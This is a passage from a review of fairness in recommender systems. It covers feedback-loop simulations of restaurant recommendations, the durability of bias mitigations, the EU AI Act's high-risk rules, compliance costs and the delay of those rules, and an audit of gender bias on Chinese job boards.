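| Item side | Whether exposure is spread evenly over items | Gini index, entropy |

Suppose a model replaces five of ten films when the prompt describes the user as a woman, and the new films suit her just as well. The first kind of test would count this as unfair, but the second would not. The reproduction of FACTER used the first kind, so the increase in CFR shows that recommendations depended more on the user's attributes, but not that anyone received worse ones. Ma and colleagues make the same point about all tests of this kind, noting that a different list may reflect a real difference in preferences. Tests of the second kind avoid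 this problem but need a reliable estimate of what each user wants.

Studies also use different data, including records of real behaviour, fixed pools of items and invented user profiles. The language model may generate the recommendation list, reorder a list from another system, or only supply descriptions of users and items. Methods that work through the prompt, such as FACTER, cannot be applied in the same way to all these setups. A formal comparison would have to fix the task and the kind of fairness before choosing the methods.

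Ma and colleagues found that researchers rarely study social bias against item providers, such as discrimination by gender or race. They attribute this to a lack of data on providers' characteristics and to the difficulty of defining what benefits a provider in each field.

### Data from randomly chosen items

Shared data splits do not help if the data favour some methods. Offline tests usually count items a user has not seen as irrelevant. A fairness method that adds a finance manager job to a bookkeeper's recommendations therefore scores lower on accuracy, even if she would have applied. One solution is to ask users to rate randomly chosen items, so that the gaps in the data no longer depend on what an earlier recommender showed. Researchers then call the missing ratings "missing at random".

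Researchers often use ratings of randomly chosen items to test debiasing methods, which correct statistical biases such as popularity bias, but rarely to test fairness methods. Petrov (2026) tested both kinds of method on four datasets in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Algorithmic Bias in Recommender Systems*. Two of the datasets, Yahoo R3 and Coat, contain ratings of this kind. The other two, MovieLens 1M and Amazon Software, record what users chose to rate. Petrov compared NDCG for lists of 20 items with the Gini index, and also analyzed users in groups based on how many popular items they had interacted with.

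Some fairness methods benefited from the random data, which are less biased, but others did not. Comparisons that rank methods on ordinary data, such as the FairDiverse demonstration, may therefore partly reflect which methods cope best with the bias in those data.

Petrov also found that debiasing methods made recommendations noticeably more diverse, although they weren't designed for fairness. They therefore belong in a comparison of fairness methods, at least when the goal is to spread exposure more evenly. The thesis doesn't show that they would help a particular group, such as women among job candidates, because a large gap between groups can remain even when exposure is spread evenly over items.

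The thesis meets the requirement for several metrics. Petrov ran the methods in one framework, RecBole, which makes it easier to give them all the same data. Few other researchers can repeat the test on new kinds of items, because few datasets contain ratings of randomly chosen items, and such ratings take time and money to collect.

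## Restaurant recommendations in four American cities, simulated over repeated retraining

One-off comparisons of methods score each recommender on behaviour that its recommendations never influenced. They therefore miss effects that can build up when recommendations change where people go and the recommender is retrained on those visits. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulated three years of this feedback loop for restaurants and other food venues in and around Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. It measured whether recommendations keep richer and poorer people apart, and how many venues lose their customers.

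*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026), the closest earlier work, used voluntary check-ins, including those of 1,083 people in New York, and set no limit on how many customers a venue could serve. Weng and colleagues used phone location data from October 2016 to March 2017 and added such a limit. They simulated 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas. The data contained no personal incomes, so they ranked neighbourhoods by median household income, divided them into four bands, and drew equal numbers of residents from each band.

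### How the loop works

Simulated residents keep the dates and durations of their recorded trips, and only the places where they eat can change. Their schedules repeat every six months. Each food trip goes as follows:

1. The software draws a maximum distance at random from the distances that residents had travelled to places new to them.
2. It finds the food venues within that distance of the resident's last stop and leaves out those that are full for the week. A venue's weekly limit is 1.5 times the visits that residents made to it in the same week of the recorded data, so two recorded visits leave room for three.
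3. The recommender ranks the remaining venues and lists the top 20.
4. The resident goes to one of the 20. The higher a venue's score, the likelier the choice.

At the end of each week, the recommender retrains on the residents' visits from the previous four months, including visits that followed its own recommendations. For example, a small café with two visits in that period would drop out of the training data if no resident picked it during the next four months, and the recommender would stop listing it. In the main simulation, residents eat only at places the recommender lists, so nobody can rediscover the café by walking past.

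Weng and colleagues compared four algorithms:

- UR-POI recommends the venues that a resident has visited most often.
- ItemKNN recommends those venues and others that share their customers.
- UserKNN recommends venues popular with the people whose visits are most similar to the resident's.
- Markov considers only the resident's last stop, and recommends places where people in general go next from that neighbourhood and type of venue.

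They also ran a control version of each algorithm that trained only once, at the start. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the two versions is due to retraining.

### Measuring segregation and lost customers

To measure segregation, the team worked out how much of the time people spend at each venue comes from each income band. This includes the time of between 65,525 and 290,977 other people per area, whose recorded visits the simulation leaves unchanged. Averaging over the venues that a resident visits gives τ₁ to τ₄, the resident's exposure to each of the four bands. The segregation score is

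*S* = ⅔ × Σ |τ − ¼|,

with the sum taken over the four bands. It is 0 if the resident's exposure is evenly split and 1 if the resident encounters only one band. Exposures of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.27, close to the average of 0.29 in Boston's recorded visits. Weng and colleagues chose this outcome because friendships across income groups are among the strongest predictors of upward mobility. The score measures only who is at the same venue, though, and most people in a restaurant never speak to those at the next table.

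The other outcome is the share of venues visited by residents in the first four months that had no simulated visitors in the last three. The team calls this "venue disappearance", but the real venues have not closed.

These are the results for Boston, averaged over the last six months of the simulation. Accuracy is each algorithm's NDCG in an ordinary offline test.

| | Accuracy | Segregation | Venues without visitors, trained once | Venues without visitors, retrained weekly |
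|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15% | 46% |
| ItemKNN | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5% | 21% |
| UserKNN | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19% | 62% |
| Markov | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12% | 47% |
| Recorded visits | – | 0.291 | – | – |

### Most of the loss came from retraining

Across the four areas, between 21% and 71% of venues lost all their simulated visitors with weekly retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss. For UR-POI in Boston, for example, 45.8% of venues lost all their visitors with retraining and 15.1% without it, so retraining accounted for (45.8 − 15.1) / 45.8, or 67%, of the loss. The 21% minimum applies to the four main algorithms. LightGCN, a neural recommender tested only in Boston, left 18% of venues without visitors.

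UR-POI was the most accurate algorithm in every area and left residents 15% to 21% more segregated than in their recorded visits. About three quarters of this increase came from retraining. People tend to return to familiar places, so an algorithm that recommends those places predicts their behaviour well. In the simulation, its recommendations also kept them going back to those places.

Among the four algorithms, greater accuracy always went with greater segregation. But an operator can have a good recommender without making the city much more segregated. ItemKNN was only 4% to 5% less accurate than UR-POI, kept segregation close to its recorded level and lost the fewest venues of the four. Low segregation alone is also a poor reason to choose an algorithm. Nobody would use a service that picked venues at random, yet random picks gave the lowest segregation score in Boston, 0.163, and left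 only 3% of venues without visitors.

UserKNN and Markov reduced income segregation below its recorded level by sending residents to the same places. Residents' visits were 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar to one another as in the recorded data, and more venues had no simulated visitors.

Residents of the poorest neighbourhoods were already the most segregated, and UR-POI raised their segregation score in Boston from 0.360 to 0.413. Weng and colleagues stress this increase, but the score of residents from the richest neighbourhoods rose by more in all four areas (in Boston from 0.256 to 0.322). The harm to venues was more clearly uneven. The odds that a venue lost all its simulated visitors were 48% lower where visits per square kilometre were one standard deviation higher, but only 8% lower where neighbourhood income was one standard deviation higher, so being in a quiet area put a venue at much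 greater risk than being in a poor one.

### Moving less popular venues up the list

The team also tested a mitigation method called tail-boost, which reorders the finished list. It gives each venue a new score:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 / log(2 + *n*) and *n* is the number of residents who visited the venue in the previous four months. The software first rescales both the old score and the bonus to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a busy restaurant has a score of 0.80 and a bonus of 0.05, and a quiet one has 0.50 and 0.90. With λ at 0.35, the busy restaurant gets 0.54 and the quiet one 0.64, so the quiet one moves ahead.

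Weng and colleagues tested tail-boost only in Boston. For each algorithm, they chose the strongest setting that cost no more than 15% of its accuracy:

| | Accuracy lost | Change in venues without visitors | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 11.3% | −58.3% | −7.0% |
| ItemKNN | 13.7% | −54.3% | −14.2% |
| UserKNN | 13.5% | −75.4% | −3.6% |
| Markov | 14.5% | −73.4% | +1.1% |

The effect on venues is large. Although it was measured in single runs, it is unlikely to be due to chance, because five repeated runs at other settings gave similar reductions. The effect on segregation is weaker. With UR-POI, residents were still 13% more segregated than in their recorded visits. When λ was lowered to 0.3, tail-boost slightly increased segregation for UR-POI and UserKNN.

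An operator using UR-POI would have done better to switch to ItemKNN than to add tail-boost. Tail-boost reduced the share of venues without visitors to about 19% but lowered accuracy by 11%. Switching to ItemKNN reduced the share to 21%, lowered accuracy by only about 4%, and reduced segregation much more than tail-boost did.

Greater mixing could also send people to venues where they feel out of place. The team therefore measured the share of each resident's venues where people from the same income band accounted for at least half of the other visitors' time. At the settings in the table, this share fell only with ItemKNN, by 7.9%.

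An existing method, xQuAD, did little to help venues in the same simulation. Depending on the setting, the number of venues without visitors fell by as much as 8.7% or rose by as much as 0.9%. This version of xQuAD matches the share of less popular venues in each list to their share of the resident's past visits. Less popular venues made up a small share of those visits, so the lists contained few of them.

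### What the simulation can establish about real cities

*Multiversal Simulacra*, a 2021 paper on simulation, explains that simulated data can differ in one chosen respect, whereas real applications differ in too many at once. Weng and colleagues' control runs are a good example. They are strong evidence that retraining causes most of the loss of visitors in this simulation, but much weaker evidence of how many restaurants in real Boston lose customers because of an app.

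The main reason is that every resident follows the recommendations on every food trip. When the team lowered this rate to between 25% and 75% in Boston, the algorithms ranked the same on segregation, but under every algorithm fewer venues lost all their visitors. The finding that at least a fifth of venues lose all their visitors therefore describes a city where nobody chooses a restaurant independently. The simulation also replays one winter's schedules for three years, during which no restaurants open and none cut prices or advertise to win customers back. The residents are people with at least 200 recorded visits, who may not eat out like everyone else.

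Other assumptions could lead the simulation to underestimate the effects. The people outside the simulation never follow a recommendation, so the mix of incomes at each venue changes less than it would if the whole city used the same app. The four algorithms are also simple, and commercial map services may behave differently. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that success in a simulation does not by itself justify claims about real settings, and the same caution applies to simulated harm.

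Better evidence would have to come from the platforms. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) calls live experiments the gold standard, but adds that their results may not carry over when conditions change. According to Mauro and colleagues, no researchers outside the companies had yet tested the effects of such platforms experimentally. The EU's detailed rules on how approved researchers can obtain platform data came out only in July 2025.

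### Few researchers test whether fairness lasts

Tests over several rounds are rare for recommenders of any kind. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a mitigation method over repeated retraining in a simulation or live experiment. Two of the 24 were not about recommenders. Thirteen (54%) reported only performance, such as how often users clicked, four reported only fairness, and seven reported both. In their table, ten studies used live experiments, and only three of those reported on fairness.

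The figure of 24 in 347 exaggerates how rare such studies are, because many of the papers the search returned were not about feedback loops. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey of popularity bias that is a better guide. It found that 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested whether the benefits of mitigation last. They ran eight recommenders and a list of the most popular items on four datasets for about 50 rounds. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it, usually at about four stars. The researchers then retrained the recommenders. They reordered the lists with either xQuAD or Calibration, which matches the popularity of the recommended items to that of the items in a user's history.

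On the film data from MovieLens 1M, both methods kept popularity bias down throughout only at high strengths (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On much sparser product data from the review site Epinions, the effect was sometimes very limited. Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that well-configured methods can have a lasting effect. This need not contradict xQuAD's poor result in the restaurant simulation, because they measured how popular the recommended items were, not how many items lost all their users. Their users also chose at random from the list, regardless of position, so an unpopular film in the top 30 was as likely to be chosen as a popular one.

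### Why a one-off ranking of methods may not hold

A one-off test compares methods trained on the same data. After the first retraining, their data differ because each method is trained partly on choices it influenced. A method that concentrates choices slightly more than another then receives more concentrated data, and the difference can grow.

When the algorithms trained only once, Markov left fewer venues without visitors than UR-POI in all four areas. With weekly retraining, it left more in Boston, Detroit and Chicago. Holzleitner and colleagues observed a similar change within a single recommender, a simple graph-based model called RP³β. On the Epinions data, it first recommended many rarely chosen items, but after a few rounds it moved increasingly towards popular ones.

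A method may also keep meeting its target while the outcome that matters gets worse. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated a social network of 1,000 members that suggests people to connect with. The majority group made up 65% of members and started with about 30% more connections per person than the minority. Without mitigation, that gap grew to 60% over 2,500 steps. Requiring equal average exposure for both groups cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of members, but the gap in connections still widened, though more slowly. The simulation assumes that people with large networks ask for recommendations more often and are more likely to connect with those they are shown, and equal exposure changes neither tendency.

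Comparing only the final states of several simulations can also mislead. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm. At the end, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied habits than those who followed them less. But each user's habits became less varied over time under every recommender, regardless of how often users followed the recommendations. Mauro and colleagues found more varied individual visits in New York by comparing different rates of following recommendations, so their result doesn't show that variety grows as the feedback loop continues.

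A method that does well on a new platform may fail on an established one. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) proposes a method, designed for new platforms, for giving creators attention according to the quality of their work. In its simulations, once a platform had run for some time with popularity out of line with quality, unfairness could become impossible for any recommender to correct.

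Most of this evidence is about items, venues and their providers. Rampisela notes that fairness to users may also change as a system learns more about them, and recommends studying it over all rounds of recommendation.

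## What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, and what is known of the costs

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. Whether a recommender is high-risk depends on its purpose, not its technique or the number of people it reaches. A matrix factorisation model can be high-risk when it ranks job applicants and almost unregulated when it ranks songs. A company that ran a restaurant recommender like those Weng and colleagues simulated would have no duty under the Act to test whether retraining causes venues to lose customers.

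Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as an employer who uses the system to sort job applications, has fewer.

### Which recommenders are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, credit, policing and employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive. Regulators therefore cannot treat a film or shopping recommender as high-risk, even if someone shows that it does harm, unless the Commission first amends the list. A second route to high-risk status covers safety components of products such as machines and medical devices, and hardly concerns recommenders.

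The most relevant entry is point 4(a), on recruiting and selecting people. Its examples are placing targeted job adverts, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The Commission interprets these broadly, so a system that orders a shortlist is covered even if a recruiter can override the ranking and makes the final decision. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as scheduling interviews, but not if the system profiles people by automatically evaluating them from their personal data. Personalised recommenders do this almost by definition, so few will qualify for the exemption.

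The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, shows where the line runs. The last row follows from the list in Annex III:

| Recommender | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for recruiters | Yes | Its scores are a main input to the decision |
| Matches jobseekers and vacancies for an employment agency | Yes | It affects who is referred and which vacancies people see |
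| Ranks self-employed workers for customers of an online platform | Yes | It affects their access to future work |
| Targets job adverts at social media users by their characteristics and behaviour | Yes | It affects who learns of a vacancy |
| Promotes an employer's image without advertising a vacancy | No | Nobody is being recruited |
| Ranks vacancies in a tool that only the candidate uses | No | The candidate controls it, not the employer |
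| Ranks films, songs, products or social media posts | No | Annex III does not list these uses |

Some job adverts also fall outside the high-risk category. One example is an advert for nurses that every visitor to a nursing website can see, because the system places it based on the site rather than the person. An advert shown only to people with a nursing licence may also be exempt, since the job requires one.

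The two examples of job matching are hard to reconcile, because both systems rank vacancies for a jobseeker. If either ranks the finance manager's post eleventh, the bookkeeper does not see it and loses the same opportunity. The Commission distinguishes them by who controls the tool. That is reasonable for an app she has chosen to help with her search, but less so for a commercial job site where employers pay to list their vacancies. If payment or profiling affects which vacancies she sees, the list starts to resemble targeted adverts, which would make the system high-risk.

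The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, so large job boards cannot yet be sure whether the Act treats them as high-risk.

### Social media and the Digital Services Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the high-risk list include the recommenders that very large social media platforms use to suggest content posted by their users. The final text left them out. The proposal did not cover shops or ordinary music streaming, so it would have left most of the recommenders in the experiments above outside the high-risk category.

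Another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including marketplaces and social networks. These platforms must assess every year whether their services, including their recommenders, endanger fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. They must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one version that does not use profiling.

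Unlike Parliament's proposal, these rules cover the ranking of products on large marketplaces. But they let platforms decide how to measure discrimination, and they do not require smaller sites to assess these risks.

A system that targets job adverts on a very large platform falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, therefore puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems built into such platforms. Checks on these systems start from the risk assessment, mitigation and audit required by the Digital Services Act.

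### Examining the data

The Act's most explicit duty on bias concerns the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must examine these data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also represent the relevant groups of people well enough for the system's purpose. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job candidates might check whether the data include too few women, or whether the recruiters whose clicks were used to train the system favoured men.

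Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that this duty covers a system's inputs, whereas most fairness metrics measure its outputs. This matters especially for rankings, because checking the training data would miss any gap in attention that appears only when the system sorts its scores.

Other provisions partly cover results. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and Meding takes these risks to include discrimination. The technical documentation must also describe the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider who ignored the finished rankings would find it hard to meet these requirements.

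### Permission to use sensitive data

Providers cannot check directly whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority unless they know which candidates belong to it. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such information, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems.

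The conditions remain strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects them and controls who can see them.
- It does not pass them on or let other parties access them.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the permitted storage period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

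A film site could now use this permission to investigate possible discrimination, but it is not required to. The ban on access by other parties would also prevent an independent researcher from repeating the test on the same sensitive data.

Gender and age are not specially protected categories, so companies can process data about them under the ordinary data protection rules. The Cagliari team's comparison of user-side methods covered only these two characteristics. The exception is therefore most useful for characteristics such as ethnicity and disability, on which recommender research has much less evidence.

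### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 addresses feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Meding notes that this provision, unlike Article 10, regulates outputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that legal scholars have paid little attention to the Act's rules on robustness.

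The wording is unclear about what counts as continuing to learn. A recruitment site that retrains its ranking every week on recruiters' clicks seems to be covered. But a vendor might sell a fixed model, collect clicks for a year and then release a new version trained on them. The feedback loop would be slower but otherwise the same, and the vendor could claim that neither version learned after its release. Article 10 offers some protection here, because it requires providers to pay special attention to data that earlier outputs may have influenced.

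Providers will also find little research on how to comply, since few of the studies that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed tested whether fairness lasts as a recommender is repeatedly retrained.

### No prescribed metric, and no standard for bias yet

None of these provisions specifies a fairness metric or sets an acceptable level of bias, and the Act does not define "bias". Meding also doubts that Article 13's duty to make systems transparent to deployers requires any particular fairness metric.

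There are good reasons not to require a single fairness metric by law. A metric that suits a shortlist of ten candidates may not suit an advert shown to a million people, and some metrics are mathematically incompatible. But a provider that is free to choose may pick whichever metric makes its system look fairest, which Meding calls "fairness hacking".

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that work on the standards fell behind. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, but it covers quality management, meaning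 how a provider organises its compliance work. The others, including one on managing bias, were still in preparation.

Meding warns that even finished standards may not be able to require tests of outputs where the Act regulates only inputs, because standards have to stay within the limits of the law. They could also create a false sense of safety.

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the Act's broad requirements into measurable tests and ran them on 12 language models. Almost all the models did poorly on the tests of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. COMPL-AI is not an official compliance check, and because its tests are for language models in general, they do not show how much exposure a recruitment system gives different groups.

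Discrimination law still applies to a system's results. Under EU law, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. An employer may therefore break the law by using a system even if its provider examined the data as the AI Act requires. Discrimination law has no universal fairness score either. It usually depends on someone noticing the disadvantage and bringing a complaint, but a woman who never saw a job advert may not know she was disadvantaged.

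### What compliance costs

In the impact assessment published with its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. Deployers might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Across the EU, the Commission expected the requirements to cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025, excluding verification costs.

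The total cost across the EU depends on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15% of all AI applications. Meding repeats this figure and refers readers to a critical assessment by Almada and Petit. The estimate also predates the final list of high-risk uses and the guidelines on interpreting it. If large job boards turn out to be covered, more companies will have to pay.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, which it attributes to the Commission: €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, or 14% to 24% of the price of a €170,000 system. The two estimates differ so much that they probably count different things. For example, one may include all the work involved and the other only the work that a careful company would not have done anyway. Mills's figure comes from a news article and should carry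 little weight without the underlying calculation. Neither estimate is specific to recommenders, and both are forecasts because the duties do not yet apply.

### Why the harm has no comparable figure

The summary of the 2021 impact assessment lists lower risks to people's safety and fundamental rights among the benefits of regulation, but it does not estimate the value of this benefit in euros. Lawmakers could therefore compare the estimated cost of compliance only with a description of the harms it would prevent.

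Estimating the harm from a biased recruitment system would take at least three numbers: how many people it ranks too low, how much each of them loses, and how much of that loss the Act would prevent. The second is hard to determine because when a biased ranking keeps a qualified woman from getting a job, someone else usually gets it. Her lost wages are largely that person's gain, so the loss to the economy may be small even when the injustice is serious. That loss comes mainly from worse matches between people and jobs, and from the effects on people who stop applying. Adding up lost wages would therefore overstate the economic cost, but counting only lost output would leave out most of what discrimination law is meant to protect.

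A break-even calculation avoids some of these problems. Suppose compliance costs €14,500, the top of the Commission's range for providers, and each wrongly rejected candidate loses €2,000 in wages before finding another job, a figure invented for this example. Preventing eight such rejections over the system's lifetime would then save candidates more than the provider spent. At the highest cost that Mills reports, it would take 21 prevented rejections. A system that ranks thousands of applicants could plausibly cause that many, but nobody knows how many the duties would prevent. Evidence from live hiring systems can help estimate how many people are affected, but not how much the Act would change that number.

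Later official documents have not supplied the missing estimate. Regulation 2026/1744 gives higher implementation costs as a reason for changing the Act, but its recitals, which set out the lawmakers' reasons, do not estimate what the changes will cost people harmed by biased systems. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that supporters of the wider package of digital reforms, which includes this regulation, expect it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That total includes savings from changes to privacy and cookie rules, so it does not show how much the changes to the high-risk AI rules would save. It also counts only savings for companies, rather than weighing overall costs against benefits.

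The Commission has since moved further away from numerical estimates. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, November 2026) describes the Commission's method for EU-funded AI researchers, which rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. The method does not use numeric scores or average the ratings across rights, so a project cannot offset serious discrimination against, say, an improvement in privacy. But the ratings cannot be added up over a whole industry or compared with the cost of compliance in euros.

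### Sixteen months' delay

The high-risk duties were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, providers of recruitment recommenders do not yet have to examine their data for bias under Article 10 or deal with feedback loops under Article 15. They can already use the permission to process sensitive data, which lawmakers brought into effect early so that providers could prepare.

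A provider that puts a type of system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type after it without meeting the requirements, until the provider significantly changes the design. Routine retraining on new clicks may not count as a design change, so an older ranking system could keep learning from biased behaviour after 2027, while a newly launched competitor would have to prevent this.

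The main argument for delay is that companies could not have known what compliance required. In August 2026 there was no harmonised standard, several countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities, and the draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk were less than three months old. Companies might have paid to follow one interpretation of the rules, only to find that the standards required another. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are the late standards and authorities and the risk of a significant rise in costs.

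In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only delayed its requirements. If that is right, companies will face the same burden in December 2027. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by Philip Haynes, places the changes within a wider debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness against protecting the public.

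The argument against delay is that it harms jobseekers, who had no part in missing the deadlines. For another sixteen months they must rely mainly on discrimination law, which is difficult to use against a ranking they cannot see. Delay also postpones the documentation that would help regulators learn how common biased rankings are, and it benefits providers who waited more than those who prepared for 2026.

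The missing standards justify postponing some duties better than others. A provider can hardly complete a formal conformity assessment while the criteria are unsettled, but it can count the women in its training data without a standard, or compare how high its system ranks women and men with similar qualifications. Lawmakers could have postponed only the formal assessment and let a basic duty to examine data apply from August 2026. They postponed both, even though in the same regulation they described detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest.

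## Gender and job recommendations on four Chinese job boards

Outsiders can check whether a job board treats women and men alike without seeing its code or waiting for a standard. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) did this on the four largest job boards in China, which together have more than 100 million active jobseekers a month. They created pairs of fictitious jobseekers who differed only in gender and compared the vacancies each received. Earlier outside audits examined job adverts on social media and had much less control over the qualifications of the people who saw them.

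### Identical profiles, two genders

All four boards require jobseekers to register as male or female. For each board, Zhang and Kuhn chose 35 combinations of industry and occupation, such as data analyst in computer software. Some were dominated by women, some by men and some by neither. For each combination in each of four cities, they created two pairs of profiles, one with three years' experience and one with 13. That made 560 profiles per board and 2,240 in total. Each pair was a woman and a man with the same education, experience, current pay and desired job, who differed only in their declared gender and a name to match it.

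The fieldwork ran from July 2020 to April 2021, and every pair followed the same schedule:

1. Both profiles went public at the same time, and the researchers immediately recorded up to 100 recommended vacancies for each.
2. Two weeks later, both logged in again. The researchers recorded each profile's top ten recommendations, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and recorded the new top ten.
3. They repeated the second step twice, two weeks apart.

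This schedule helps to separate the effects of matching on a profile's content from those of learning from behaviour. At the first login, the jobseeker has not clicked on anything and no recruiter has seen the profile, so the board can use only the profile's content. Over the next two weeks, recruiters can view the profile and the board can learn from their reactions. Once the jobseeker has applied for jobs, the board can also learn from those applications. Content matching may still carry old biases, because a board can train it on the past behaviour of other jobseekers and recruiters.

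### Small differences in a familiar direction

On average, 87.6% of the adverts were the same for the woman and the man in a pair. Across all recommendations, the adverts shown to women listed 0.2% lower pay, required 0.9% less experience and came from large firms slightly less often. Education requirements did not differ significantly.

To compare the wording, Zhang and Kuhn identified 172 common words and phrases and gave each up to four points for how strongly it fits a female stereotype. The points came from published word lists, a survey on an international platform, a survey in China and ChatGPT. "Patient" has four points, "administrative" three and "flexible" one, so an advert with these three words and none of the others scores 8. Women's recommendations scored 0.07 standard deviations higher than men's. They more often mentioned maternity leave, regular hours and a candidate's figure,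 while men's more often mentioned leadership, night work and commission.

At the first login, the gaps in experience and wording were already statistically significant, but the pay gap was not. The profiles in each pair were otherwise identical, so the boards must have used gender as a direct input, which China permits. They could in theory have inferred gender from the name, but Zhang and Kuhn think this unlikely when the form states it.

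The 12.4% of adverts that differed would not by themselves prove this, because two identical male applicants might also receive different lists. For example, a board may spread applicants across vacancies so that no employer gets too many. The experiment didn't compare identical applicants of the same gender, so it can't show how much of the 12.4% has such causes.

### How 0.58 became 0.07

Zhang and Kuhn (2024), in an earlier version of *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, reported a gap in stereotypically female content of 0.58 standard deviations. It came from the same experiment. The 2024 version compared only the adverts that one member of a pair saw and the other did not, while the 2025 version emphasises the average over everything each of them saw:

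| Difference between women's and men's adverts | Adverts shown to only one of the pair | All recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.54% lower for women | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.19% lower | 0.9% lower |
| Stereotypically female content | 0.576 standard deviations higher | 0.07 higher |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.132 standard deviations lower | 0.016 lower |

A simple formula links the two columns:

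gap over all recommendations = share of adverts that differ × gap among those adverts.

For stereotypically female content, this gives 0.124 × 0.576 = 0.07. The shared adverts add nothing to the gap because they are identical.

Both numbers are correct, but a writer could use one to claim that adverts shown only to women are far more stereotyped than those shown only to men, and the other to claim that women and men see almost the same jobs. For example, the word "figure" was about 18 percentage points more common in the adverts that only women saw than in those that only men saw. Over whole lists, this means that in every 1,000 recommendations, a woman would see about 23 more adverts mentioning a candidate's figure than a man would.

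The smaller number better reflects what a jobseeker experiences, because she sees the whole list. It is also less sensitive to chance. If a board swapped some adverts at random, more of them would be unique to one gender, but the average gap among those would shrink, so the smaller number, which is the product of the two, would stay about the same. The larger number is more useful for studying which kinds of job a board associates with women.

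Neither number depends on the order of the vacancies. A vacancy that is first on his list and tenth on hers counts as shared, although position bias makes her less likely to notice it. When Zhang and Kuhn took order into account, the differences between the lists were larger but followed similar patterns, so they kept the simpler measure. They do not report a pay gap weighted by exposure, which would show whether women's lists place the better-paid vacancies lower.

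### Does the gap grow with use?

The choice of metric also affects the explanation for the gap. Zhang and Kuhn conclude that content matching can explain essentially all of it. Among adverts recommended to only one gender, the gap in stereotypically female content was already 0.55 at the first login, compared with 0.58 over the whole experiment.

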